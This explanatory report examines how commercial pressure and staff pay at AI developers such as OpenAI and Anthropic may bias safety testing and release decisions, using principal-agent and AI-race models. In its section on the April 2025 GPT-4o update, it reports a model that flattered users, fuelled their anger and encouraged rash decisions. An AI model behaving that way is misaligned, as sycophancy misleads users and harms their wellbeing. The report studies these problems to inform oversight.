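# Incentive contracts for AI safety staff and the effect of commercial pressure on safety decisions

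## Who makes safety decisions at an AI developer and how they are paid

AI developers are the companies that train and release frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Before a release, some safety staff test the new system for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and others build protections against misuse. Executives then decide whether to release the system, delay it, restrict it or stop it. This release decision also covers use inside the company, because employees often work with a new model before any customer does.

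An AI developer usually earns more by releasing early. Commercial pressure is the gain it expects from releasing sooner or building more capability, plus the loss it expects from delay. The people who judge the danger work for the company under this pressure and commonly own some of its shares. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s in principal-agent theory. One of their standard remedies is the incentive contract, which ties part of a worker's pay to results. For safety staff, the result would have to be something like a danger found or a protection that holds, and the reward would have to outweigh whatever they gain from a quick release.

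### From training to release

OpenAI's published procedure, the *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could widen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to meet Californian and European law, but described the older document as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

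Risk evaluators are the safety staff whose findings feed the release decision. They start work while the model is still in training or soon after, setting it tasks such as attacking a practice network and judging which threshold it has reached. A judgment of High is expensive for the company because the model then has to wait for its safeguards. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI had its Preparedness team gather this evidence and send regular reports to an internal advisory body. A test that turns up nothing may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluators ran out of time. Only the evaluators know how many approaches they tried and which odd results they left unexplained.

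Protection engineers respond to the risks that tests find. They train the model to refuse certain requests, build filters and monitoring that catch misuse, and limit who can use the riskiest functions. They know about weaknesses that others don't, such as a filter that works in English but fails in another language, or a patch finished the night before the review.

The evidence then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, which can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The executives know things that the evaluators and engineers mostly do not, such as when a rival plans to launch, how sales are going and what the company has promised its investors. The committee's directors know the model least well.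 According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs them on the safety evaluations for major releases, so they normally learn the findings from the people whose decision they oversee.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts more of its reasoning into written Risk Reports. Under the current rules, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and an outside trust must approve a report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is how much the company's own model adds to existing dangers. Anthropic has since added a requirement to brief the trust regularly. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also committed the company to letting staff report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. Anonymous reporting makes sense only if employees sometimes know of breaches that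 their managers have missed and might hesitate to report them under their own names.

### Principals, agents and contracts

Principal-agent theory deals with this kind of gap. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes it as the study of the opportunities, costs and tradeoffs of delegating economic activity, and names Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) as the classic paper. Kolt applies the theory to AI software that acts for its users, but here "agent" means a person or a group of people.

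A *principal* delegates work to an *agent*, who has information or interests of their own. When executives ask a risk evaluator whether a model has reached the High threshold, the executives are the principal and the evaluator is the agent.

*Moral hazard* arises when the principal cannot observe the agent's effort and the agent bears the burden of that effort. An evaluator might spend three days or three weeks trying to get a model to show a dangerous skill. In either case, the evaluator may report that the tests found no sign of the skill, and an executive who reads that finding cannot tell how much work went into it. The extra weeks take up the evaluator's evenings and weekends and bring no visible credit.

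*Hidden information* is a fact that the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, a protection engineer might discover that a filter fails when a user spreads a forbidden request over several messages. The engineer has done the work but can choose whether to report the unwelcome result.

A *performance-linked contract* makes part of the pay depend on a measured result. In its simplest form:

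*w = s + b · x*

Here *w* is total pay, *s* is the fixed salary and *x* is the measured result. The *incentive strength*, *b*, is how much pay changes when the measured result changes by one unit. In an invented example, a developer pays an evaluator $400,000 a year plus $5,000 for each dangerous behaviour that a second team confirms. Ten confirmed findings bring the total to $450,000. If the developer raises *b* to $20,000, each finding adds four times as much to the evaluator's pay, and ten findings bring the total to $600,000.

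The difficulty is that *x*, the number of findings, depends not only on the evaluator's effort but also on how dangerous the model is and on luck. Economists often write *x = e + ε*, where *e* is effort and *ε* is everything else. A diligent evaluator who is assigned a harmless model finds little and earns little, and the larger *b* is, the more of the evaluator's income depends on *ε*.

Company shares fit the same formula. The measured result is the share price, and the incentive strength is the number of shares the employee holds.

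### The chain of principals

The relationship between evaluator and executive is the last link in a longer chain. The public bears much of the harm if a dangerous system gets out. Shareholders provide the money, and directors act on their behalf and oversee the executives, who hire the safety staff and set their work. Each party in the middle of the chain is an agent of the party above it and a principal to the party below it, and at each step the principal has less information than the agent.

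The public has the least influence over a developer because it has no contract with the company and no vote on its board. Some developers include the public's interests in their charters. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors, while the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Employees get a special class of share with a vote on a few questions, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

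So the order from public to safety staff is a simplification. An evaluator who owns ordinary shares is also a very small shareholder, near the top of the chain, and gains or loses with the others. The simplification still helps show what a staff contract can change. A contract between executives and evaluators affects the bottom link. It may get the evaluators to find out and report what the executives want to know, but it does not change what the executives want.

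### Salary, bonus and equity

Salary is the fixed part of pay. A bonus is cash on top of salary, which the employer may tie to a result or simply to staying. *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* (Jacobs) reports that OpenAI gave some staff one-time retention bonuses in August 2025, a few worth millions of dollars, after Meta had hired away more than 20 OpenAI employees.

Equity is pay in company shares or in rights to them. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* explains the two usual forms. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company sets in advance. If that price is $10 and the share is worth $50, the employee can buy it at a $40 discount.

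Employees come to own their equity gradually, on a vesting schedule. Many technology companies spread vesting over four years, with nothing vesting before the first anniversary, a rule known as the cliff. In SmartAsset's example of a 20,000-share award, someone who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, someone who leaves after 12 months gets 5,000 shares, and the full award takes 48 months to vest. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has a grant that follows this schedule. He received 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each when he joined in 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a quarter of them vested after a year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on 18 November 2026. At that price, each of Rao's options was worth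 $81.70 before tax.

OpenAI has ended its vesting cliff, the period new employees had to wait before any of their equity vested. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that the company cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change that summer. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), OpenAI's aim was to encourage new employees "to take risks without fear of being let go" before they had any equity. OpenAI had staff in general in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a newly hired evaluator with an unwelcome finding. An evaluator dismissed in the fifth month would have lost the whole award under the old rule, but would now lose only the part that has not yet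 vested, which in the first year is still most of it.

Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years of service, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that they also could not vest until the registration for the company's public offering took effect. Safety staff who held these units therefore had a personal interest in the listing going ahead.

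Employees of a private company cannot easily sell their vested shares, because there is no open market for them. OpenAI's staff have relied on sales that the company arranges. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. They had to have held the shares for two years, according to Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported that the company itself bought back about $7 billion more from its staff in August 2026. A public listing reduces the company's control over sales, though not immediately. At Anthropic, eligible employees could transfer up to 10% of their covered holdings from the first day of trading and a further 35% after the 2026 annual results, according to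 the filing terms reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

### How much is at stake

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged roughly $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000, according to figures the company gave investors, which Jacobs cites from the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper found that this was 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. A few enormous packages for star researchers pull the average up, so it doesn't show what a typical employee or a risk evaluator earns.

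In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the executive in charge of its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). Some technical roles at OpenAI have similar salaries, which can exceed $500,000. Rogelberg doesn't give the equity's value. If it matched the company average, it would be worth nearly three times the salary, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce a year's award by $150,000.

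Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise prices at the end of June 2026, IBTimes UK reports. About half of that value had vested. The company had 5,300 employees three months later, but the filing does not show how the options are spread across the workforce. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, so an employee with 10,000 shares was $285,000 richer on paper than at the previous evening's offering price.

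Executives have far more money tied to the share price. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025, about three quarters of it in stock units and options. The company says it pays its leaders mainly in equity to keep them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Amodei's existing stake is worth far more than the annual award. Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, so a one-dollar change in the share price changes each founder's wealth by about $240 million. All seven have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, which considerably reduces their personal gain, although they can revoke the pledges. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified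 that he holds a stake of roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

Anthropic's outside directors will receive stock worth $325,000 a year on top of $100,000 in cash, while the chair of the trust gets a fixed fee, according to a second article on the filing, from Financial Express. Most people in the decision chain therefore have some pay that rises with the value of the company. Vesting rewards them for staying and shares reward them for the company's growth, but neither is tied to how well anyone tested a model. People disagree about whether risk evaluators should hold shares at all.

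On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outsiders can check such a promise only against the company's later decisions. Does commercial pressure bias what safety staff report and what executives decide, and if so, can safety staff's contracts correct the bias?

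## How commercial pressure can change a safety decision

A developer's decision to release a system with a known danger may be sound, because delay has drawbacks too and the executives may have weighed both fairly. Commercial pressure biases the decision when the developer releases a system that it would have held back if its executives had seen all the evidence, believed it and counted all the harm.

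### Three routes to a biased decision

The first way commercial pressure can change a safety decision is through *partial harm*. The executives know the risk, but most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, so they weigh the whole gain from an early release against only part of the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two reasons why a company may escape some of the cost. It cannot pay out more than it owns, however much harm it does (*judgment-proofness*), and it may hope for a government bailout.

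In cases of *underestimated risk*, executives would bear the harm and have the evidence in front of them, but they believe the danger is smaller than the evidence shows. Trout treats this as a separate distortion and expects it to be common in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed startups and optimistic founders. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding that the industry misjudges its risks. But his general point does not depend on that interest, because a company can misjudge a risk even when it would pay for all the harm.

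The remaining route is *filtered evidence*, in which executives reason well from a report that leaves something out. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a manager may cut an odd result from a summary because nobody could explain it.

Commercial pressure can change a safety decision in different ways, and these need different remedies. When executives know the risk but expect others to bear some of the harm, a law that makes the developer pay for more of it changes their calculation, while complete test records do nothing. Complete records are the remedy when test results are filtered out before reaching executives, since the law would not supply the missing results. A contract with a risk evaluator can help mainly with this second problem.

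### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release. More testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 2% to 1%, but the delay would cost the developer $200 million in profit. Waiting would reduce the expected harm to society from $2 billion to $1 billion, a gain five times as large as the developer's lost profit.

If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss falls from $200 million to $100 million. Waiting is worth $100 million to the company and costs it $200 million, so it releases. In general, a developer that cares only about profit waits if:

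*k · d · H > C*

Here *k* is the share of the harm that the developer bears, *d* is how much it believes the testing would reduce the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of delay. With the other numbers fixed, the developer waits only if it bears more than a fifth of the harm.

The other two routes can lead to the same release. Suppose the developer would bear the whole $100 billion, but the executives have persuaded themselves that more testing would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. They value the wait at $100 million and release. Or suppose the executives are unbiased, but the report they receive omits a weakness that an engineer found in a filter. If they estimate from the remaining evidence that more testing would cut the risk by a tenth of a point, they also release.

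| Case | Share of harm borne | Risk reduction the executives expect | Value of waiting to the developer | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 100% | 1 point | $1 billion | $200 million | Wait |
| Partial harm | 10% | 1 point | $100 million | $200 million | Release |
| Underestimated risk | 100% | 0.1 point | $100 million | $200 million | Release |
| Filtered evidence | 100% | 0.1 point | $100 million | $200 million | Release |
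| Reasoned trade-off | 100% | 1 point | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Release |

In the last row, the developer counts all the harm, sees all the evidence and still releases, because delay is very expensive. An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell this case from the three above it.

The outcome is also weak evidence of how the decision was made, because 98% of the biased releases cause no disaster and some well-reasoned ones end badly. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would have to find out who would have paid for the harm, compare the executives' risk estimate with an independent one, and check the report the executives read against the original test records.

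Distortions too small to change a decision individually can also change it together. Suppose the developer bears half the harm, the missing evidence hides half the benefit of testing, and the executives believe only half of what the remaining evidence shows. Any one of these distortions alone leaves waiting worth $500 million, and any two leave it worth $250 million, so the developer still waits. All three reduce its value to $125 million, and the developer releases without waiting. Fixing any one of them would therefore change the decision.

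The example leaves out the customers. If they would lose more than $800 million by going without the model during the delay, releasing it would be right for society as well, whatever the executives' reasons. But a delay may harm customers less than that, because some of the business the developer loses goes to rivals, and customers who buy a similar product elsewhere lose little.

### What rivals add

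Suppose a developer bears 30% of the harm. Waiting is worth $300 million to it and costs $200 million, so it waits. If a rival is about to launch, waiting would also lose the developer a contract worth $150 million in profit. Waiting then costs $350 million, so the developer releases the model, even though the model is as dangerous as before. If the rival's system carries the same danger and reaches the public anyway, waiting also prevents less of the harm.

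Formal work on this problem in AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but if the winning team has taken too few, there may be a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that a firm improves its chance of winning by cutting safety, but also encourages its competitors to do the same.

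The restatement gives each firm's expected payoff, averaged over the firms' possible abilities, as:

*payoff = S · [1/n + (1 − e) · (n − 1)/n]*

*S* is the expected level of safety and *e* is the enmity between firms. When *e* is 0, a firm values a rival's safe victory as much as its own. It gets the full value of *S* whoever wins, so it has no reason to take risks to get ahead. When *e* is 1, a rival's victory is worth nothing to it. With three firms, each then gets only a third of *S* on average, and can improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions.

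*Racing to the precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports the surprising result that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other.

More recent work supports the conclusion about extra teams, with some exceptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

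They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Executives could therefore see the danger clearly and still race. The same cutoff determines whether extra resources improve safety. Below it, they can, because each firm can use them for precautions as well as speed.

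*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the loosest restrictions in the group determine the chance of catastrophe. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore weakens itself without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and only the player who most values winning determines which levels can last.

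In this model, recklessness is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join, because a small increase in strength is less likely to change who wins a crowded contest. Polborn measures this effect by (*n* − 1)/*n*², which is 0.25 for two players, about 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. The result depends on the prize being small compared with the catastrophe. If the most reckless player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe, his formula implies that a third competitor makes matters worse. A developer that would bear only a small part of the harm could easily be such a player.

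### When rivals can slow down together

Executives often argue that if they slow down, a rival will go ahead anyway. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when that argument is right. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at its own steady rate. When the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Racing* means developing at full speed throughout. *Pacing* means, roughly, that the leader waits for the threshold and its rival to catch up, after which both firms advance with the threshold.

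The result depends on the hazard of racing, which is roughly the rate at which disaster strikes firms that go at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

*(1 − g) · (α − β)* and *(1 − g) · α*

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, α is how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how much its rival's progress lowers it. Only racing is stable below the lower cutoff, and only pacing is stable above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

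In one of their numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, two level firms that pace together each earn 0.40 in discounted profit per unit of current profit, against about 0.34 if both race. Both would prefer to pace together, but neither can make that happen alone. A firm with a small lead that slows down until a determined racer catches up, and then races again, earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximizing firm would still keep racing.

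In this model, firms can sustain pacing more easily when safety research moves faster, the hazard is higher or the firms are more patient. But executives act on their own estimate of the hazard. If commercial pressure makes that estimate too low, they may race when accurate beliefs would have allowed them to slow down together.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see a rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys what it has built. A long delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival can respond. When the hazard is in a middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

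This seems to conflict with Armstrong and his co-authors' finding that information increases the danger. In their model, each team makes its decision once, so learning about a rival can only change how much risk it takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, so they can punish a rival that breaks away. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes an earlier model that falls between the two, in which revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is very fierce and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

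In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took some account of the harm to society would find pacing easier. The model also has only two firms, and safety progress does not depend on what they spend on it, so the model is of little use for deciding how a developer should divide its budget.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

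Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate and quantify the reasons for racing. He models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts in every scientific field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research effort for all three and maximizes their joint payoff.

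A developer in this model gives up a month only if the month makes the takeoff sufficiently safer. Gan calls the required reduction in cumulative hazard the *hurdle*. It has three parts for a racing developer:

- Discounting contributes 0.25% a month, because the developer would rather have its profit sooner.
- Shared hazard adds 0.50%, because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own research creates.
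- The contest for the commercial prize adds 7.5%, because arriving earlier than the others improves the odds of winning it.

The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule removes the contest part because one of the developers wins the prize no matter how fast they all go.

Gan also calculates what happens to the danger when he removes the contest, the shared-hazard problem or both.

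| What developers respond to | Hurdle, % a month | Share of computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and a third of the hazard they add | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| The contest, and all the hazard they add | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the hazard they add | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan attributes 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule to the contest, averaging two estimates. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard also has more reason to chase the prize.

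Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the scenario's figures as judgments. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that developers discount the future at 3% a year and that the commercial prize makes up half of what they stand to gain.

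He also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and adjusts the strength of the contest until they choose to do so. The 7.5% is therefore what discounting and shared hazard don't explain. It measures how strong the contest would have to be in this scenario, and he has not observed any real developer's motives.

Different assumptions weaken the result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes developers choose the research effort that Gan assumed. The common rule maximizes the developers' own payoff. It is not an ideal for society, because it leaves out the harm to other people and the benefit that customers get from earlier AI.

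In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and developers keep going at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But racing developers respond by moving faster, so it falls only to 66%. Their extra speed cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

### An experiment on falling behind

All of these models assume that people respond sensibly to incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behaved in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a participant forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied.

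That chance rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those who faced 60%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

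Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it. The coefficient in their fullest model was 0.607 (*p* = 0.002), which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the model's other variables were at their baseline.

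Race position mattered less consistently. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), and lost it when the researchers excluded first-round choices from the model. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with a lead raising the odds of another Unsafe choice. Falling behind may well push people towards risk, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

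The experiment also has two limits that matter for AI developers. Every pair competed under the same rules, and without a group that had no rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The setback affected only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas a developer's mistake can harm millions of people who had no part in the decision. The experiment therefore does not test the partial-harm route.

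### When the market rewards safety

Commercial pressure can also make a developer more cautious. Customers may refuse to buy a product they don't trust, and an accident can damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. Suppose that in the $100 billion example, customers would pay an extra $120 million for the more thoroughly tested model. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm now gains $220 million from waiting and loses $200 million, so it waits.

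Jensen and colleagues use self-driving cars to make a similar point. People are unlikely to buy one that performs well but crashes often, so the maker has to deliver both performance and safety. In such a market, the usual conflict between the two can shrink or disappear.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows how competition itself can raise spending on safety. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In his example these are travel agencies that use it as a chatbot, and the chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency suffers the damage to its reputation, and it can reduce the number of such errors by paying for extra safety training. Tsoy writes an agency's cost per unit as:

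*c = a + b / m^β*

The first part, *a*, is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The second is the cost of accidents, which falls as the amount of safety-training data, *m*, increases. β measures how quickly it falls. If β were one half, four times as much data would halve the cost of accidents.

A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Tsoy finds that agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. Gan's developers speed up for a similar reason, since each hopes to take business from the others. Competition makes companies put more effort into whatever wins customers, which includes avoiding errors in the travel market and means arriving early in Gan's race.

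The result holds under several conditions. The businesses using the model must lose reputation or face penalties when it causes accidents. Extra safety training must not make the model less useful. The errors must be fairly minor ones that companies can reduce steadily with more data, such as offensive language or unqualified advice. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

Frontier developers are also in a different position from the travel agencies. When OpenAI or Anthropic supplies a model to other businesses, it is the provider, and Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every business that uses the model, but it can recover only some of that benefit through fees.

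Trout similarly distinguishes between kinds of accident, arguing that markets deter small risks and harm to a company's own customers fairly well, since those customers can take their business elsewhere. Markets are much worse at preventing a catastrophe that harms people who never bought the product. Concern for reputation is also a weak protection against such a catastrophe. A disaster on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt the reputation of the whole AI industry, including careful companies, so the developer that caused it would bear only part of that damage.

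A court can make a developer compensate anyone it harms, including people who are not its customers. In the $100 billion example, a developer that expected to pay more than a fifth of the damage would wait. But a company with $10 billion in assets cannot pay more than a tenth of that damage, whatever a court decides. The largest developers could pay much more, but the damage from the worst disasters that safety staff test for could exceed even their resources.

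Safety may also help developers recruit. They compete hard for researchers, some of whom may prefer an employer they consider careful. None of the models above includes this effect, so they cannot be used to estimate its size. The effect is probably limited, because staff who own shares also gain from rapid growth.

Customers and job applicants can reward careful testing only if they can recognize it. A buyer can see that a chatbot gives bad travel advice, but cannot easily see that a developer cut a month from its tests for a rare catastrophe. The buyer depends on what the developer chooses to publish about those tests.

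## Documented safety decisions under commercial pressure, 2024 to 2026

Developers disclose little about how they make release decisions, but a few decisions from 2024 to 2026 are documented well enough to examine. Commercial pressure seems to have outweighed safety concerns in some of them, while in others a developer accepted delays or lost revenue for the sake of safety. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies, journalists who spoke to staff, or people who had already resigned.

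### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and they began restoring the previous version on Monday.

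OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery partly to training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the part of the score that had kept flattery in check.

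In the review before launch, automated test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it, and a week later said that this was "the wrong call".

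OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, sales target or rival. The link to commercial pressure is indirect. User approval helps sell a consumer product, and OpenAI relied on it both to train the model and to clear it for release. But a manager with no interest in revenue might also have trusted the user trial over the testers. The trial produced numbers, while the testers had only an impression, and some of them were more worried about tone and style. Nobody had told the decision-makers that the model would encourage rash behaviour.

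To separate the two explanations, we would need to know what OpenAI does when testers like a model and users don't. If it holds back those models but releases ones that users like and testers don't, then user approval is deciding launches. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good and the only evidence against release is qualitative, which gives testers' impressions more weight. A bonus for confirmed findings would have paid these testers nothing before launch, because no test existed that could confirm what they had noticed.

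### Shorter tests and the clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework nine days before the GPT-4o release. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it tests faster because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore relies on automated tests that can keep pace, and adds slower investigations by experts.

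Automation can make a test quicker without making it worse, so a shorter review doesn't prove that OpenAI tested less. But a company's release schedule is a commercial choice, and releasing more often leaves its evaluators less time for each model. To judge a shorter review, an outsider would need to know whether the evaluators were still finding problems when they stopped.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline because its teams wanted to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. Some tests had still omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Omitting these can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be small and extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed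 work. Nothing in its account points to commercial pressure.

OpenAI's revised framework also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI.

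This clause is written evidence that a rival's conduct can lower a developer's standards, though not that OpenAI has lowered its own. A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm if it is already available elsewhere. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased, while a rival is taking its customers. If several developers have such clauses, one careless release can allow all of them to loosen their safeguards, and each can regard its own contribution to the risk as small.

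### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026.

A week earlier, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei had described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" in a podcast interview. Amodei said Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. The company had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Semafor reported that an executive linked the policy change to competitors, telling *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if they were "blazing ahead".

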